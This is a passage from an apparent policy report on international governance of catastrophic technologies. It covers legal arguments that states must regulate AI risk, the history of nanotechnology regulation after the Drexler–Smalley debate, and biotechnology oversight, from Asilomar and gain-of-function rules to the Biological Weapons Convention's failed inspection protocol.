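Finding a gap in international law does not reveal its cause. Nobody verifies compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, whereas molecular manufacturing may lack a treaty because few governments think it is possible. These gaps call for different remedies, since the first reflects opposition and the second may reflect indifference. Other gaps may not need a treaty. For example, scientists and space agencies search for asteroids reasonably well with little binding law.

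### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that even without a dedicated treaty, international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They begin with the precautionary principle. Under the well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Treaties on climate, the sea and biodiversity contain versions of the principle, and courts and trade agreements have applied similar reasoning to public health. Druzin and colleagues conclude that precaution is now a general principle of international law and extends to dangerous technologies.

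A 2011 advisory opinion supports the view that the precautionary principle requires action and does not merely permit it. In that opinion, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the duty of due diligence and advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is incomplete.

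Druzin and colleagues also consider the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats to life as well as to refrain from killing them. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has applied it to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes. States must also regulate private companies to meet this duty, which can extend to harm in other countries. On this view, a state where companies develop advanced AI must assess the danger and maintain laws to control it, which could include licensing and supervision. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form the rules should take.

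Druzin and colleagues' argument has weak points at each step, several of which they acknowledge. The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law, and some scholars say it applies only to the environment. What the principle requires is also unclear. Druzin and colleagues suggest that AI developers should have to prove their products safe, but in a 2010 judgment on pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden of proof.

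The right to life is a firmer basis, but the precedents do not closely match the risks from AI. In a 1998 case about a threatened individual, the European Court required a "real and immediate risk" that the authorities knew or should have known about. Druzin and colleagues rely on later decisions about longer-term risks, including the Human Rights Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders that Australia had failed to protect them from rising seas. The Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, though it did find violations of other rights. Scientists also agreed that the sea was rising, whereas they disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

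Other critics object to precaution itself. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain while the existential danger is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, has warned that a strong precautionary principle can forbid every option, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself supports precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This answers the claim that precaution is always irrational, but it leaves open how much medical progress, for example, a government should give up for a given precaution.

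A duty also needs a court or committee that can hear complaints. Human rights law already has such bodies, which Druzin and colleagues see as an advantage, but these bodies have little authority over the two leading AI powers, China and the United States. China has signed but not ratified the treaty that the Human Rights Committee monitors, and the United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the committee. Druzin and colleagues hold that the right to life binds every state as customary law, so both countries would still have the duty. But a ruling is more likely in Europe, where governments have less control over the companies that build frontier AI.

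## Nanotechnology: from self-replicating machines to product safety rules

Government rules on nanotechnology cover nanomaterials already on sale. In the early 2000s, much of the public argument was about tiny machines that could copy themselves without limit. By 2006 that danger had almost disappeared from official policy, and regulators were studying sunscreen ingredients. The change happened without a catastrophe, a ban or a decisive experiment. The case shows how a feared risk can disappear from policy while scientists still disagree about whether it is real.

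### Drexler's assemblers and Joy's alarm

K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecule-sized machines that he called assemblers. They would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that the molecules bonded where a designer wanted. An assembler that could build almost anything could also build another assembler. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one machine would become about 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler's worst case, in which such machines escaped and kept multiplying, became known as "grey goo".

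Drexler also expected enormous benefits, and he never asked for research to stop. He thought that assemblers would be built anyway, and that the danger therefore made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, drafted voluntary safety guidelines for developers.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in *Wired*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. According to The Register (2000), he feared destructive self-replication more than twentieth-century weapons because the new technologies would not need huge facilities. Joy wanted scientists to give up all research on self-replicating technologies. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil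 (2000) replied that such technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better answer.

### A research programme with something to lose

Joy's essay appeared three months after President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates American government research in the field. Most of the money went to new materials, electronics and medicine, and hardly any to assemblers. But Drexler had popularised the word "nanotechnology" for his machines, and researchers in many loosely related fields now used it for their own work. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that nanotechnology was never really a new scientific field (Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*). Research on better batteries therefore shared a label and a budget line with machines that some people feared could end the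 world.

Talk of controls on molecular manufacturing alarmed scientists and companies who had no plans to build an assembler, because their work was also called "nanotechnology" and they depended on public support for the field. The economic models were therefore wrong to predict that nobody would lobby against such controls.

Their fears grew that January, when the ETC Group, a campaign group that had previously fought genetically modified crops, called for a halt in *The Big Down* (2003). The report put public spending on nanoscale research in the United States, Japan and Europe at about $2 billion a year. It said that molecular manufacturing must not go ahead, even in the laboratory, until society had understood and assessed it, and proposed an international convention for evaluating new technologies. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), nanotechnology officials and observers thought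 the report raised important questions but called its recommendations misguided. Even the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which took the dangers of molecular manufacturing very seriously, opposed a general halt to research in *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003).

By April the ETC Group was emphasising a more immediate problem. *Size Matters!* (2003) called for a mandatory moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles, which were already in sunscreens and cosmetics. Regulators did not test nanoscale versions of substances they had already approved in larger particles, and two recent studies suggested that carbon nanotubes could damage the lungs of mice. Later that month the ETC Group (2003) connected the two concerns, arguing that an industry that could not be trusted with nanoparticles would have no credibility on molecular self-assembly. The campaign could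 now point to products, victims and a gap in the law, none of which it had when warning about assemblers.

### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley of Rice University was the most prominent critic of assemblers. He had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for helping to discover fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules) and had campaigned for the national research programme. In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between him and Drexler, with Baum's introduction, *Nanotechnology* (2003).

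Smalley had made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to steer every atom near the reaction site. Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would bond to the finger and could not be released.

Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and need nothing else to hold them. Enzymes already do precise chemistry without fingers, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins.

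Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes and asked where an assembler would get enzyme-like molecules and how it would replace damaged ones. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make materials that are unstable in water, and living things do not make steel or silicon crystals. He argued that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

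Drexler replied that the comparison was only an analogy. In his later designs, conveyors and positioning devices in a desktop factory would bring molecules together without enzymes or living cells. The factory could keep molecules apart until they were meant to react, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Drexler claimed that, with well-chosen molecules, the factory could carry out a million or more steps per second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

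Smalley made his best argument in his last letter. He accepted that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and a robot arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide them along it. An enzyme can, because it surrounds the molecules with a large and intricate structure. When a reaction gave the wrong result, Drexler proposed changing the conditions or choosing a different product. Smalley suspected that this would leave very few reactions that worked reliably.

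Smalley's argument about water was weaker. Industry makes silicon crystals without water, and Drexler wrote in June 2004 that no scientist he had heard from would endorse the argument, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004). But the doubt about how many reactions would work was serious, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out every step of one simple organic reaction, which supported his principle but was far from a working factory.

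The letters were also about politics. Drexler accused Smalley of trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility, and quoted him as saying that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology. Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He described reading 30 essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating machines were possible, and said most of those children were deeply worried.

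### How the machines left the agenda

President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* two days after the exchange appeared. The act authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies over four years. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was about $25 million, or 0.7 per cent, although other agencies could also pay for safety research.

An earlier House version of the bill had called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", a different process in which molecules fall into place without a machine to position them, as water molecules do when they form ice. Drexler's supporters blamed the change on lobbying by the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association. Congress still ordered a second study, on responsible development, that was to cover self-replicating machines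 and their release into the environment. But the act restricted nothing, and both studies were to happen only once.

Some commentators thought Congress had funded something different from what it had been promised. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that when lawmakers discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had in mind Drexler's factories rather than the stain-resistant trousers that companies were selling. On this account, the programme drew on Drexler's promises even though its leaders rejected his warnings.

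In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published a paper on how to manufacture safely with molecular machines. They argued that a factory whose parts could not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator required. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the runaway replicator scenario an "obsolete distraction" and wished he had given it a duller name.

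He stood by the rest of his warning, writing that physical law did not forbid runaway replication and that the chief danger was what people would deliberately do with powerful technology while competing for wealth and military advantage. Robert Freitas, another researcher in the field, similarly dismissed accidental grey goo in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006) but thought that someone might make it on purpose. The distinction had little effect on the public debate. Newspapers could report that the man who came up with grey goo had abandoned the idea, but an arms race in weapons that did not exist was harder to picture.

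The following month, Britain's national academies of science and engineering reported on the field at the government's request. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) discussed grey goo only in an annex, which said that the peer-reviewed literature contained no evidence that self-replicating machines were possible and that mainstream science and industry had no interest in building them. The main safety recommendations were for research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure to them, though the academies considered nanoparticles only one small area of the field. The lack of scientific interest in self-replicating machines is a fair reason to treat the risk as less urgent, though it does not prove that they are impossible.

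*Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the National Research Council study that Congress had ordered, found that self-assembly could make materials and fairly simple devices but not very complex products, because it has no way of correcting mistakes. If each part had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending up in the wrong place, a device with 1,000 parts would come out perfect about 90 per cent of the time, but one with 100,000 parts would do so less than once in 20,000 attempts.

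The committee then went beyond its instructions to consider machines that build complex products with molecular precision. It judged that Drexler's calculations used accepted science but that experiments had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such machines might become. The committee compared this work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, which was sound in principle long before anyone could build the rocket. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

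The National Academies report neither vindicated nor dismissed molecular manufacturing. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* described it as support for more research, which is fair. But the government did not launch a large programme of such experiments. In 2008 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, which manages several American national laboratories, published a roadmap for the field, and most later work was small in scale.

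The research programme continued without a new law. In 2008 the House voted 407 to 6 to reauthorise it, but the Senate took no action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013). A later edition records that further bills in the next few years also failed. A bill can evidently fail in Congress with almost no opposition, so the absence of a law on molecular manufacturing does not by itself show that anyone blocked one.

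### From voluntary reports to compulsory ones

Existing institutions could regulate nanoparticles much more easily than assemblers. Agencies already regulated chemicals, cosmetics and workplaces, toxicologists could expose mice to a particle and examine their lungs, and companies could report what they sold. The main difficulty was that regulators did not know which nanomaterials were on the market or in what quantities.

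Britain and the United States first asked companies to volunteer information about their nanomaterials. The British scheme ran from September 2006 to September 2008 and received only about a dozen submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency started its own scheme in January 2008. By the end of that year, 29 companies had reported on 123 materials, and only four companies had agreed to help develop further safety data. The agency estimated that companies had left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale.

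Companies had good reasons not to report. Reporting took staff time and could expose trade secrets, and a firm that disclosed a possible hazard might attract regulation that its silent competitors avoided.

In 2013 France began requiring anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form to declare it. In the first year the register received more than 3,400 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes. These figures are not directly comparable with the British and American ones because the French register includes distributors. Much of the tonnage also consisted of materials that industry had used for decades, such as carbon black and silica. Still, the difference is too large for counting rules alone to explain. Belgium and Denmark set up their own registers, but the European Commission decided against one for the whole European Union (EU)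 and funded a public information website instead.

The EU put its main requirements into existing law. Its chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007 and requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. REACH covered nanomaterials from the start but did not mention them. Since January 2020, companies have had to describe each nanoscale form of a registered substance and show that it is safe. The registration threshold is still one tonne a year, 10,000 times the French one. Cosmetics have stricter rules, and since 2013 manufacturers have had to identify nanoscale ingredients on the label. The Commission also recommended a voluntary code of conduct for nanoscience in 2008.

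Since August 2017, American companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency how much of a nanoscale substance they make, how they use it and what they know about its hazards. The rule took effect more than nine years after the voluntary scheme began. It exempts small firms and does not require new safety tests.

This fits what the economic models predict for nanomaterials, but none of these rules would detect or restrain work on molecular manufacturing. A research team could build a working assembler without selling enough of anything to reach a reporting threshold.

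### Suppression or good judgement?

On one reading, scientists and funders pushed aside a real risk to protect their field. They had a motive. Smalley worried openly that talk of danger threatened public support, and Drexler complained that scientists had falsely denied his original ideas in trying to separate other research from grey goo. The timing also supports this reading. Congress changed the question in 2003, three years before the American committee that examined the technical case most closely issued its report, which did not find molecular manufacturing impossible.

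Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, give some support to this reading. They studied the exchange between Drexler and Smalley as part of a political process that settled what counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for it, with consequences for funding and legislation. They argue that publications that stand between research journals and the popular press, such as *Chemical & Engineering News*, reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed positions. Readers of the four letters had to choose between Drexler's claim that molecular factories could be built and Smalley's claim that they were impossible. None of the letters defended the more accurate answer, that nobody yet knew.

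Their analysis explains how the boundary formed, but it cannot settle whether assemblers would work, because people with a financial interest in a conclusion can still be right. Later events favour the other reading, that institutions were right to drop an implausible risk. Drexler himself abandoned the accident scenario. American funding priorities did not bind other governments, and the military rewards he described would have given them a strong reason to try to build an assembler, yet none is known to have done so. A secret programme is possible, but a successful one would be hard to hide for twenty years.

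The evidence suggests that officials were right to put nanoparticles first, because people were already inhaling them and putting them on their skin, and right not to ban research on a machine that nobody knew how to build. Their mistake was to stop considering such a machine when they should only have given it low priority. Treder and Phoenix's *Small Machines, Big Choices* still argued that molecular manufacturing could set off an arms race and might need international regulation, but no agency was responsible for checking every few years whether the technology was closer to being built. A small panel could have done this for a tiny fraction of the research budget.

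In Nathan and Hyams's terms, this neglect was partly entrenched and partly an oversight. Researchers had an interest in keeping assemblers out of the programme's public image, and that interest was hard to change. But very few people had a reason to oppose a quiet technical review, especially after 2006, when the field's funding was secure.

### Where matters stand in 2025 and 2026

Research on placing atoms one by one has advanced, mostly for other purposes. The National Research Council's committee cited Australian physicists who put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. That work now produces experimental quantum processors. Zyvex Labs in Texas develops related tools for patterning silicon, and CBN Nano Technologies in Canada holds patents by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle on building structures by mechanically positioning molecules. These methods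 make small structures slowly under tightly controlled conditions, and none is a general-purpose factory, let alone one that could copy itself.

American law on the subject has hardly changed. The 2003 act, as amended up to December 2022, still requires only one study of self-assembly and one of responsible development, with no further assessment of self-replicating machines. It also requires an outside review of the whole programme every four years, so Congress or the programme's managers could add self-replicating machines to that review without creating a new institution.

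Current regulation covers particular substances. Since 2025 the EU has banned a group of nanomaterials from cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum and copper. In August 2025 its Court of Justice upheld the annulment of a rule classifying certain powders of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, as suspected causes of cancer when inhaled. Producers had contested the classification for years over how to interpret a single study of rats.

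## Biotechnology: research oversight and the weapons ban

Biologists have been able to move genes between organisms since the early 1970s, whereas nobody has built a molecular assembler. Governments deal with the dangers of biotechnology through two largely separate arrangements. Each country mostly oversees its own peaceful research, through safety guidelines and conditions on grants, and a treaty that nearly every state has joined bans biological weapons. Both arrangements date from the mid-1970s, and governments have found them much harder to strengthen than to start.

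### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

The first controls on genetic engineering came from the people doing it. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how researchers at a 1973 conference learned that laboratories in California could combine DNA from different sources and copy it in bacteria. Some of them wrote to the US National Academies to suggest a study of the possible hazards. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published a second letter, asking scientists to put off certain experiments until an international conference could discuss them. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied, even though no accident had happened and the researchers thought direct harm unlikely.

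About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975. After three days they agreed that experiments with a higher estimated risk should require tighter containment. They also agreed to keep postponing some experiments, including those with DNA from organisms that cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology, issued guidelines based on these recommendations in 1976, and universities that ignored them risked losing their grants.

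Conditions in 1975 favoured agreement. Only a few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and in the United States most of them depended on the same funder. No company yet had a product to protect. Joining the pause delayed a researcher's work by some months, whereas refusing could have lost her the respect of her colleagues. Scientists also had reason to fear that Congress would write stricter rules if they did nothing. Sundaram asks whether they were trying to forestall outside regulation by visibly acting first. If so, they succeeded, since Congress debated several bills in 1977 but passed none. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978, after the early experiments had caused no known harm.

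Critics have objected that the discussion was too narrow. Apart from the biologists, the conference included a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, wrote that the meeting treated genetic engineering as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, because biologists could agree on how well a laboratory should contain its bacteria but would have split over whether some research should happen at all. It also meant that the guidelines dealt with accidents, and no agency was responsible for considering whether someone might misuse published results.

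### The bird flu papers

Misuse became the central issue in 2011, when two NIH-funded teams submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in Wisconsin. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, note that the natural virus had killed 60 per cent of people with reported infections, although mild cases may have gone unreported.

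In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year. Experts at a WHO meeting in February favoured full publication. In March, after seeing revised papers, the board also backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that year.

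Withholding the methods failed partly because nobody had a workable system for sharing the details only with health officials in countries with bird flu, who wanted the results so that they could watch for similar changes in wild viruses. The teams had also finished the work and discussed it with colleagues. The Dutch government did have a legal power, and it made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

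American officials concluded that they had to act before an experiment began. In March 2012 the government required its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for work whose results others could easily misuse.

### Funders as regulators

In 2014 a series of accidents at American government laboratories weakened the argument that mistakes do not happen at the best facilities. An error at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Comparable accidents had happened at laboratories in other countries. Baum and Wilson mention several SARS infections from laboratories in 2003 and a leaking pipe that apparently released foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007.

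That October the White House halted new federal funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious. It did not need the agreement of Congress or other countries. This fits the economic models' prediction that a public funder can restrict dangerous research without waiting for a treaty.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for proposals likely to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In the first five years its reviewers considered only three projects. The definition of such a pathogen was narrow, and the funding agency decided which proposals to send for review, so an NIH official who thought a project valuable also decided whether anyone outside the agency should examine its risks. In January 2023 the Government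 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the department for not making clear how likely a dangerous result had to be before a proposal qualified for review.

In May 2024 the White House published a new policy, to take effect a year later, that covered more pathogens and more kinds of experiment. Researchers and their universities had to identify risky proposals, and the riskiest also needed approval from the department that would fund them. But the policy applied only to federally funded research, so a private company that financed its own experiments could still do them without review, as it could in 1976.

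### Did Covid-19 help?

Several of the officials Nathan and Hyams interviewed expected reform only after a disaster. Covid-19 did bring new rules, but it also turned pathogen research into a partisan issue in the United States.

Much of the division came from the dispute over where the virus originated. The NIH had funded some coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, and many Republicans came to believe that the virus had escaped from the institute. American intelligence agencies disagree. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, though with low confidence, while other agencies favoured natural infection. Amid this dispute, many virologists took demands for tighter oversight as accusations.

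After the pandemic began, lawmakers passed restrictions that had previously gained little support. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding certain pathogen research in "countries of concern", including China, and in 2023 Florida banned research that makes potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous.

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump went further by signing an executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research. It ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it at home until the government had a new policy. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The NIH asked its grantees to report relevant projects and suspended dozens of them that summer, including some on tuberculosis. The order gave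 officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September without a replacement, leaving researchers under a broad suspension whose exact scope was still unsettled.

The pandemic made it easier to restrict research but harder to agree on a good oversight system. Oversight depends on researchers to identify which of their own experiments might be dangerous, and people who expect to lose their grants have a reason to describe their work as harmless. Some tightening would probably have come anyway, since the advisory board took up the 2017 review system in January 2020, before the pandemic reached most countries. The polarisation seems to be more about laboratories and blame than about preparedness in general, since majorities in both parties in the American surveys on disaster spending wanted the government to prepare better for pandemics.

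International cooperation followed a similar course. Covid-19 led to the WHO pandemic agreement, but a seventh round of talks on its unfinished part ended in July 2026 without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). By then the United States, which had the largest budget for pathogen research, had left the WHO.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

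Laboratories can order genes from companies that make DNA to customers' specifications. A company that screens its orders compares each one with the genes of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is before shipping. Screening has political advantages because it inconveniences few legitimate researchers and a fairly small number of companies would have to carry it out. Leading suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and have screened voluntarily since then.

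Voluntary screening rewards suppliers that skip it. Suppose checks account for $5 of the price of a $100 order. A supplier that does no checks can charge $95 and earn the same profit, and anyone planning an attack will also prefer that supplier. If 19 of 20 companies screen, the last one can undo much of the protection they provide. Companies that already pay for checks therefore have a reason to want a law that binds their rivals, although industry usually resists regulation.

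In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. The framework needed no vote in Congress, but a later president could also undo it without one. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed that deadline too.

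A statute would be harder to reverse. American legislators from both parties have introduced bills on screening. One, introduced early in 2026 by the senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would have the Commerce Department make screening compulsory. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, includes duties for DNA suppliers but needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. At the end of 2025, no law in the United States, Britain or the EU required every supplier to screen.

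Organised opposition does not easily explain the delay, since the largest suppliers already do what a law would require. Screening has received too little attention, as did the nanotechnology bill that lapsed in the Senate. In Nathan and Hyams's terms, this looks more like neglect by oversight than entrenched neglect, so a committed senator or minister could change it. A national law would still not cover suppliers abroad.

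### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. It bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons and now has 189 parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025).

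States could agree to the ban largely because they gave up little by doing so. President Nixon had ended America's offensive programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for germ weapons in a country with nuclear ones. The treaty also required no inspections. It relied on the parties to police one another, as Ward (2004) explains in *The BWC Protocol*. A state that suspected cheating could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

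The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that a weapons programme had existed there, but Ward writes that Russian diplomats repeated the meat story during later talks on inspections.

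The parties have never created an organisation to carry out the convention. Its Implementation Support Unit, which mainly organises meetings and collects reports, grew from three staff to four after a decision in 2022. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an introductory booklet with figures from September 2024, gives an annual budget of just over $2.1 million. That is less than a thirtieth of what the chemical weapons inspectorate spends. The parties are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants, but even in a record year only 113 did so.

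### Why the inspection protocol failed

In the early 1990s, revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspections. The United States blocked formal negotiations in 1991 because it doubted that any international body could verify compliance. According to Ward, the Clinton administration shared that doubt but thought that more openness might still deter cheating. Negotiations on an additional treaty, called a protocol, began in 1995.

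By 2001 the draft protocol had three main parts. States would declare their most relevant facilities, inspectors would visit some of these, and a state could demand an investigation if it suspected a violation. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, had reduced 343 pages of disputed wording to a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that his government could not accept the compromise even with changes. Talks collapsed soon afterwards, as Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*.

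*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) mainly argues that inspection does not work for biology as it does for chemistry. The chemicals needed for poison gas come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. A state can list all these plants, and an unlisted one is grounds for suspicion. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of such facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often.

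Routine visits could easily miss a secret weapons programme. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country has 10,000 suitable facilities, declares 200 of them and receives four visits a year, each to a different declared site. If the programme were at a facility chosen at random, the chance of inspectors visiting it that year would be 1 in 2,500. A government that wanted to cheat could lower the chance further by using an undeclared site. Mahley added that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to have a weapons programme.

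This is a strong case against relying on random visits, but the draft's supporters hoped that declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less sure that it could hide a programme. They did not expect random visits to find weapons by chance. An investigation responds to a specific suspicion, raised for example by an intelligence report, so the number of facilities in the country matters much less. Mahley replied that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information. If he was right, no protocol could have verified compliance, although one might still have deterred some violations.

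He also objected that inspectors would learn too much. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and therefore the most secrets to protect. Inspections could also expose companies' secrets, because a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. The draft allowed a facility to shield such information, but a facility that did so often might look suspicious.

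Industry influenced the outcome, though probably less than the government's own doubts. The main association of American drug makers had opposed routine visits during the negotiations. American chemical manufacturers had helped to design the inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to ratify it, but supporters of the biological protocol had no comparable ally. Still, the Clinton administration had heard the same complaints from drug companies and kept negotiating, so industry pressure alone does not explain why the United States withdrew in 2001. The new Bush administration was more sceptical of such agreements. CBS News, in *U.S. Rejects Anti-Germ Warfare Pact*, noted that Europeans were already criticising the administration over climate change and the small-arms trade.

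The Arms Control Association, an American group that supported the draft, pointed to its confidentiality provisions and warned that rejection would be "a stunning mistake". At a conference later that year, Cuba accused the United States of having demanded weaker clauses and then rejecting the text partly because it was weak, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. Every limit on what inspectors may see protects a legitimate secret, but it also makes inspections less useful and therefore harder to justify to a sceptical legislature. The protocol would have needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, and Mahley doubted that it could get one.

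Ward argues that the talks would have failed even if the United States had stayed. The negotiators needed consensus, and several governments made demands that others would never accept. Russia wanted to define the convention's terms and set quantities of pathogens below which a facility would count as compliant. The convention bans pathogens based on their intended use, so a fixed limit would have let violators safely keep any amount below it. Russia also wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, who had revealed much of the Soviet programme.

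Developing countries instead wanted aid for laboratories and vaccine plants. Members of the convention promise to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and many developing countries felt that richer ones had not kept that promise. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an attempt to abolish the Australia Group, through which exporting states coordinate controls on sensitive goods. Their proposal would have required a state that refused to sell equipment to defend the refusal before an expert panel, where it might have had to reveal its intelligence sources to win.

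Ward's account is useful on what each side demanded, but he often infers bad motives from negotiating positions. There is also evidence against his account. The Acronym Institute reported that some fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, had backed concluding the negotiations just before Mahley spoke. Some delegates suspected that others endorsed the text because they expected the United States to reject it. The American decision was enough to end the talks, but nobody can tell whether the protocol would have passed without it.

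### The working group of 2022

For two decades after 2001, the parties met but did not negotiate on verification. In December 2022 they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, possibly including binding measures. Its seven topics included compliance, verification and international assistance. They also asked the group to design two new mechanisms, one to review advances in science and one to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. The pairing reflects the old bargain, because the states that most want assistance are reluctant to accept progress on other issues without it.

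The group also works by consensus. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), a report by the observer Richard Guthrie, identifies Russia and Iran as the countries that have blocked agreement in recent years. Late in 2024 Russia blocked a plan to adopt the two mechanisms early, citing an interpretation of the group's mandate that hardly anyone else shared. Iran insists on equal treatment for all seven topics. The parties had hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but its December session closed without a final report. The annual meeting that followed could not adopt its rules of procedure and ended on the first of its three scheduled days, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records.

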